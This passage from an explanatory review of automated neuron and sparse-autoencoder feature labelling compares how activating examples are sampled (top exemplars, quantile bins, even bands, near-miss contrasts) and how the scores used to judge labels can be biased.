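| How the examples are drawn | Share from the weakest 82% of firings | Share above half the maximum |
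| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally from ten even bands | 10% | 50% |
| Equally from ten quantile bins | 82% | 0.02% |
| From the top 1,000 of 100 million firings | 0% | 100% |

With 40 examples, even bands would give the explainer 20 from the upper half of the range, while quantile bins would almost certainly give it none. Labels from quantile bins better represent what usually makes the neuron fire, but labels from even bands better show how the examples change as the activation rises. Neither method is simply correct, and papers that report sampling "across the range" should specify which one they used. The activations of sparse autoencoder features may be less skewed than this, which would make the two samples more alike.

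### Labels that are too narrow or too vague

Paulo and colleagues built an automatic pipeline for labelling sparse autoencoder features and compared several ways of choosing examples. They collected activations over 10 million tokens, the words and word fragments a language model reads. For each feature, they showed 40 activating passages of 32 tokens each to the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B.

Labels based only on the top-activating passages were often concise and specific. They described those passages accurately but not the rest. Sampling at random from a broader set produced labels that covered more varied passages but sometimes described the strongest ones less well. Sampling equally from ten quantile bins could make a label too broad to be meaningful.

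One of their labels is "prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", with a note that these often indicate a return or reversal. The passages include "circle back", "forced to retreat" and "regression". The label "return" alone might have missed "regression". But the longer label also covers "walk north", which involves no return, and a reader can't tell from the label whether the feature fires for that phrase.

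The table above suggests one reason for vague labels. Most examples in a quantile sample are weak, and for many of the image neurons that La Rosa and colleagues examined, the weakest activations had no specific concept. An explainer that must find what 40 passages have in common, when many are close to noise, will tend to write a label like "words in various contexts". Setting a minimum activation might help, but the researcher would then have to justify the cut-off.

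Top examples can also produce labels that are too broad. A blog post from EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, describes a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If every top example says "don't stop", an explainer might write "the word 'stop' after 'don't'", which is too narrow, or "the word 'stop'", which is too broad. More activating examples would correct the narrow label by including "won't stop", but correcting the broad one requires examples where "stop" appears and the feature doesn't fire.

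Another way to avoid vague labels is to keep the wide sample but sort it before labelling. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, did this for transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what a layer computes instead of rebuilding its activations. They divided each feature's activations into 20 bins and drew 100 examples. An activation i in a bin b that holds n_b activations had the weight

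wᵢ = 1 / n_b^0.9

A bin with n_b activations therefore has a total weight of n_b^0.1, so a bin with 10,000 times as many activations as another contributes only about 2.5 times as many examples. The bins are called quantile bins, but true quantile bins would hold equal numbers of activations, so the weights would make no difference. The bins used here are probably closer to even bands of activation values.

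They then grouped the examples by which earlier features and attention heads had contributed to the activation, and had the explainer label each group separately before combining the labels. (An attention head is the part of a language model that brings in information from earlier words.) Features in layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B averaged 4.5 groups, compared with 1.05 in the first layer. They report that when a feature has one dominant concept, an explainer that sees only the strongest examples almost always describes only that concept.

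The results don't settle whether the wider sample was better. The best scores came from labels based on top examples, but those examples came from 2.3 billion tokens, while the wide sample came from only 24 million. Labels from the wide sample were competitive and sometimes beat existing methods that used the larger dataset. Drawing a wide sample from the larger dataset would have separated the effect of range from the effect of size. The paper still concludes that sampling the full distribution gives a more faithful picture, which is plausible but not established by these scores.

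Storage requirements may explain the missing comparison. To keep a feature's top examples, a program only has to store and update a short list. To sample the whole range, Golimblevskaia and colleagues stored every activation, which took about 12 GB per layer even for the small dataset. A feature can also fire too rarely to provide enough examples for a wide sample. In one large autoencoder that Paulo and colleagues used, 30% of the features fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, and half of those never fired.

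### Top exemplars are still common

Much work in 2025 and 2026 still chose examples from the highest activations. MaxAct*, a method that Golimblevskaia and colleagues used for comparison, keeps a feature's 1,000 highest activations and draws 15 of them at random. This gives more varied examples than taking the top 15, but how much of the activation range they cover depends on how often the feature fires. The 1,000 are the top 0.05% for a feature that fires two million times and the top half for one that fires 2,000 times. Over 2.3 billion tokens, even a feature that fires only 200 times per 10 million tokens would fire about 46,000 times, and MaxAct* would draw from only the top 2%.

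Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled the 458,752 Llama neurons in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. Their explainer model wrote 25 candidate labels from 10 to 20 top exemplars at a time, and a program kept the highest-scoring label. They labelled the most positive and most negative activations separately, since these neurons can have either. At about $0.046 per neuron, the whole set would cost around $21,000. Paulo and colleagues estimate $200 for a million features, but that covers only writing the labels.

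Generating many candidate labels helps. For neuron 8883 in layer 31, the texts were in several languages and looked unrelated. Four of the five candidates shown scored 0.28 or less, including one about stability and reliability. The fifth, a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. A person reading the texts for their meaning could easily have missed the shared fragments.

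But keeping the best of 25 labels also strengthens the effect of any bias in the score. The score used the 20 strongest texts from data set aside for scoring, plus five random ones. If one candidate described the top texts perfectly and another was slightly worse on those but also covered the middle of the range, the program would keep the first. The automatic labels scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for labels written by people. They are therefore better at predicting activations on mostly top-activating text, but they may not describe the neurons better overall.

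Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a behaviour they wanted to understand sometimes depended on activations in lower quantiles. Some neurons that contributed a lot to the behaviour had activations outside the range their labels were based on. This matters because the labels are meant to help people investigate such behaviour. The researchers planned to extend the labels to lower quantiles.

*NeuronScope* (2026) also starts with high-activation texts, but treats the explainer's description as a rough draft. One agent splits the draft into simpler parts, another groups those parts by meaning, and a third revises each description after measuring the neuron's activations. This should help when a neuron's strongest texts cover several concepts. It is less likely to help with a concept that appears only at lower activations, because the draft would not mention it.

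Measuring activations doesn't guarantee a good name either. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) used an agent that can run experiments on images to name a small set of sparse autoencoder features. It named one feature "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several of the ten images that activated the feature most strongly had a gripped handle that more plausibly belonged to a chainsaw. The images shared a pattern, something like a mechanical part with a handle, but the name was too specific. A person caught this mistake by looking at the top images alone. Stammer and colleagues needed only 34 of the autoencoder's 8,192 features for this dataset, so they could reasonably expect people to check every name.

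### Adding similar images that don't activate the neuron

The "stop" example shows why an explainer needs examples of what doesn't activate a neuron. Random examples work poorly for this because they differ from the top ones in too many ways. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) uses near misses instead. For each top-activating image x⁺, it finds the most similar image x⁻ whose activation is below the neuron's average. It measures similarity by comparing the lists of numbers, φ(x), that a model like CLIP produces for each image.

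They use these pairs in two ways. One is to show a language model both sets of images and ask what is present in the first but not the second. For 200 features with three labels each, this raised the number of distinct labels from 390 to 529 out of 600. The correlation between labels and activations improved for all but one of the explainers tested, and the largest improvement was over 18%.

The other is to choose the best label from a list by calculation. Before comparing an image with each label, they remove what it shares with its near miss:

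v = φ(x⁺) − γ (φ(x⁺) · φ(x⁻)) φ(x⁻)

γ sets how much of the component along x⁻ to remove, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. For one feature, nearly all the top images showed a spider on a web, and other methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". The near misses contained insects and spiders but no webs. Removing the shared part left "spider web", which activated the feature strongly. One of the feature's top five images showed a web with no spider, which supports the new label.

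The calculation can also remove too much. Another feature responded to elephants, and its near misses were other animals in similar places. After the subtraction, the method chose "elephant tree", a kind of plant. With γ at 0.5, it chose "African elephant". On skin images, where the similarity model barely distinguished the two sets, full subtraction did worse than no subtraction.

Bouanani and colleagues compared their method with three others on two ResNets and two sparse autoencoders. They measured how strongly images generated from a label activate the neuron, as a share of its maximum activation, and how well the label predicts the neuron's activations across real photographs. These are the averages when every method chose from the same basic list of labels.

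| Method | Activation on generated images | Correlation on real images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SemanticLens (top images) | 35.7% | 0.23 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38.5% | 0.24 |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection | 40.9% | 0.24 |
| Linear Explanations (whole range) | 37.1% | 0.28 |

Across all the experiments with natural images, the contrastive method did better on the first measure than SemanticLens (by 14%), Linear Explanations (by about 11%) and CLIP-Dissect (by 6%). But Linear Explanations, the method behind the snow-and-dogs neuron described earlier, did best on the second measure. Its lead was no larger than the standard errors of about 0.04, though it appeared with every list of labels tested.

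We would expect this disagreement if the choice of range affects both how labels are produced and how they are scored. The first measure gives high scores to labels that name whatever activates the neuron most, which suits a method that starts from top images. The second uses all activations, and Linear Explanations was fitted to all of them. Bouanani and colleagues similarly conclude that its labels may be better aligned with the entire range. Someone who looked at only one column could reasonably choose either method, depending on the column.

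Near misses are a good test of whether something that merely accompanies the concept is misleading the labeller. But they don't replace sampling the full range, because they all lie below the neuron's average activation over the dataset, and the method uses no images between that average and the top 30. A neuron that responds strongly to spider webs and moderately to lace could still get the label "spider web".

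### Testing the scores themselves

Researchers have begun to test the scores used to compare labelling methods. EleutherAI argues that correlation with simulated activations favours broad labels. If a neuron fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. A simulator given that label could mark every "stop" and still get a high correlation, because very few of the scored texts would contain "stop" without "don't" or "won't" before it.

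Paulo and colleagues proposed yes-or-no tests that take less compute. In detection, a language model reads a label and a passage and says whether the passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some words in the passage are marked, and the model says whether they are the ones that activate the feature. Because each answer is short, researchers can test passages from more of the activation range. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* score uses fuzzing on activating passages from different quantiles and on other passages in which the same proportion of words is marked at random.

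These tests penalize a label for missing weak activations much more than correlation does, because a barely positive activation counts as much as the maximum. This helps find labels that fit only the strongest activations, but it may be too harsh a penalty for a label that fails only on near-zero activations, which might be noise. Reporting the detection score separately for each activation band would avoid having to choose how much weight to give weak activations.

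No choice of passages will help much if a feature's clearest pattern isn't in the input. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation, but they found no simple description of the texts that activate it. The feature's detection score was 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for guessing when half the passages activate the feature.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* also tested existing measures by making large changes to the concept labels. Many common measures gave nearly the same score afterwards, so a high score on one of these measures is weak evidence that a label is right.

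Human judges don't solve the problem if they see only the highest-activating inputs. In *Beyond Top Activations* (CVPR 2026), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues argue that crowdsourced evaluations typically cover only these inputs and are therefore unreliable. They propose two techniques to make wider evaluations accurate and affordable.

The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* suggests that labels from language models might be better for sparse autoencoder features than for ordinary neurons, because the features are more monosemantic and top inputs alone can describe them better. Golimblevskaia and colleagues start from nearly the same premise but think top examples make most sense for ordinary neurons, whose activations are often noisy, and that a feature designed to represent one concept is worth examining across its whole range.

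If a feature represents the same concept across its whole activation range, its top examples are enough to name it, and a wide sample mostly adds noise. But researchers can only find out whether it does by checking weaker activations too. Writing the label from strong examples and scoring it on the whole range would keep the label specific while still testing it on weaker activations, where it is most likely to fail.
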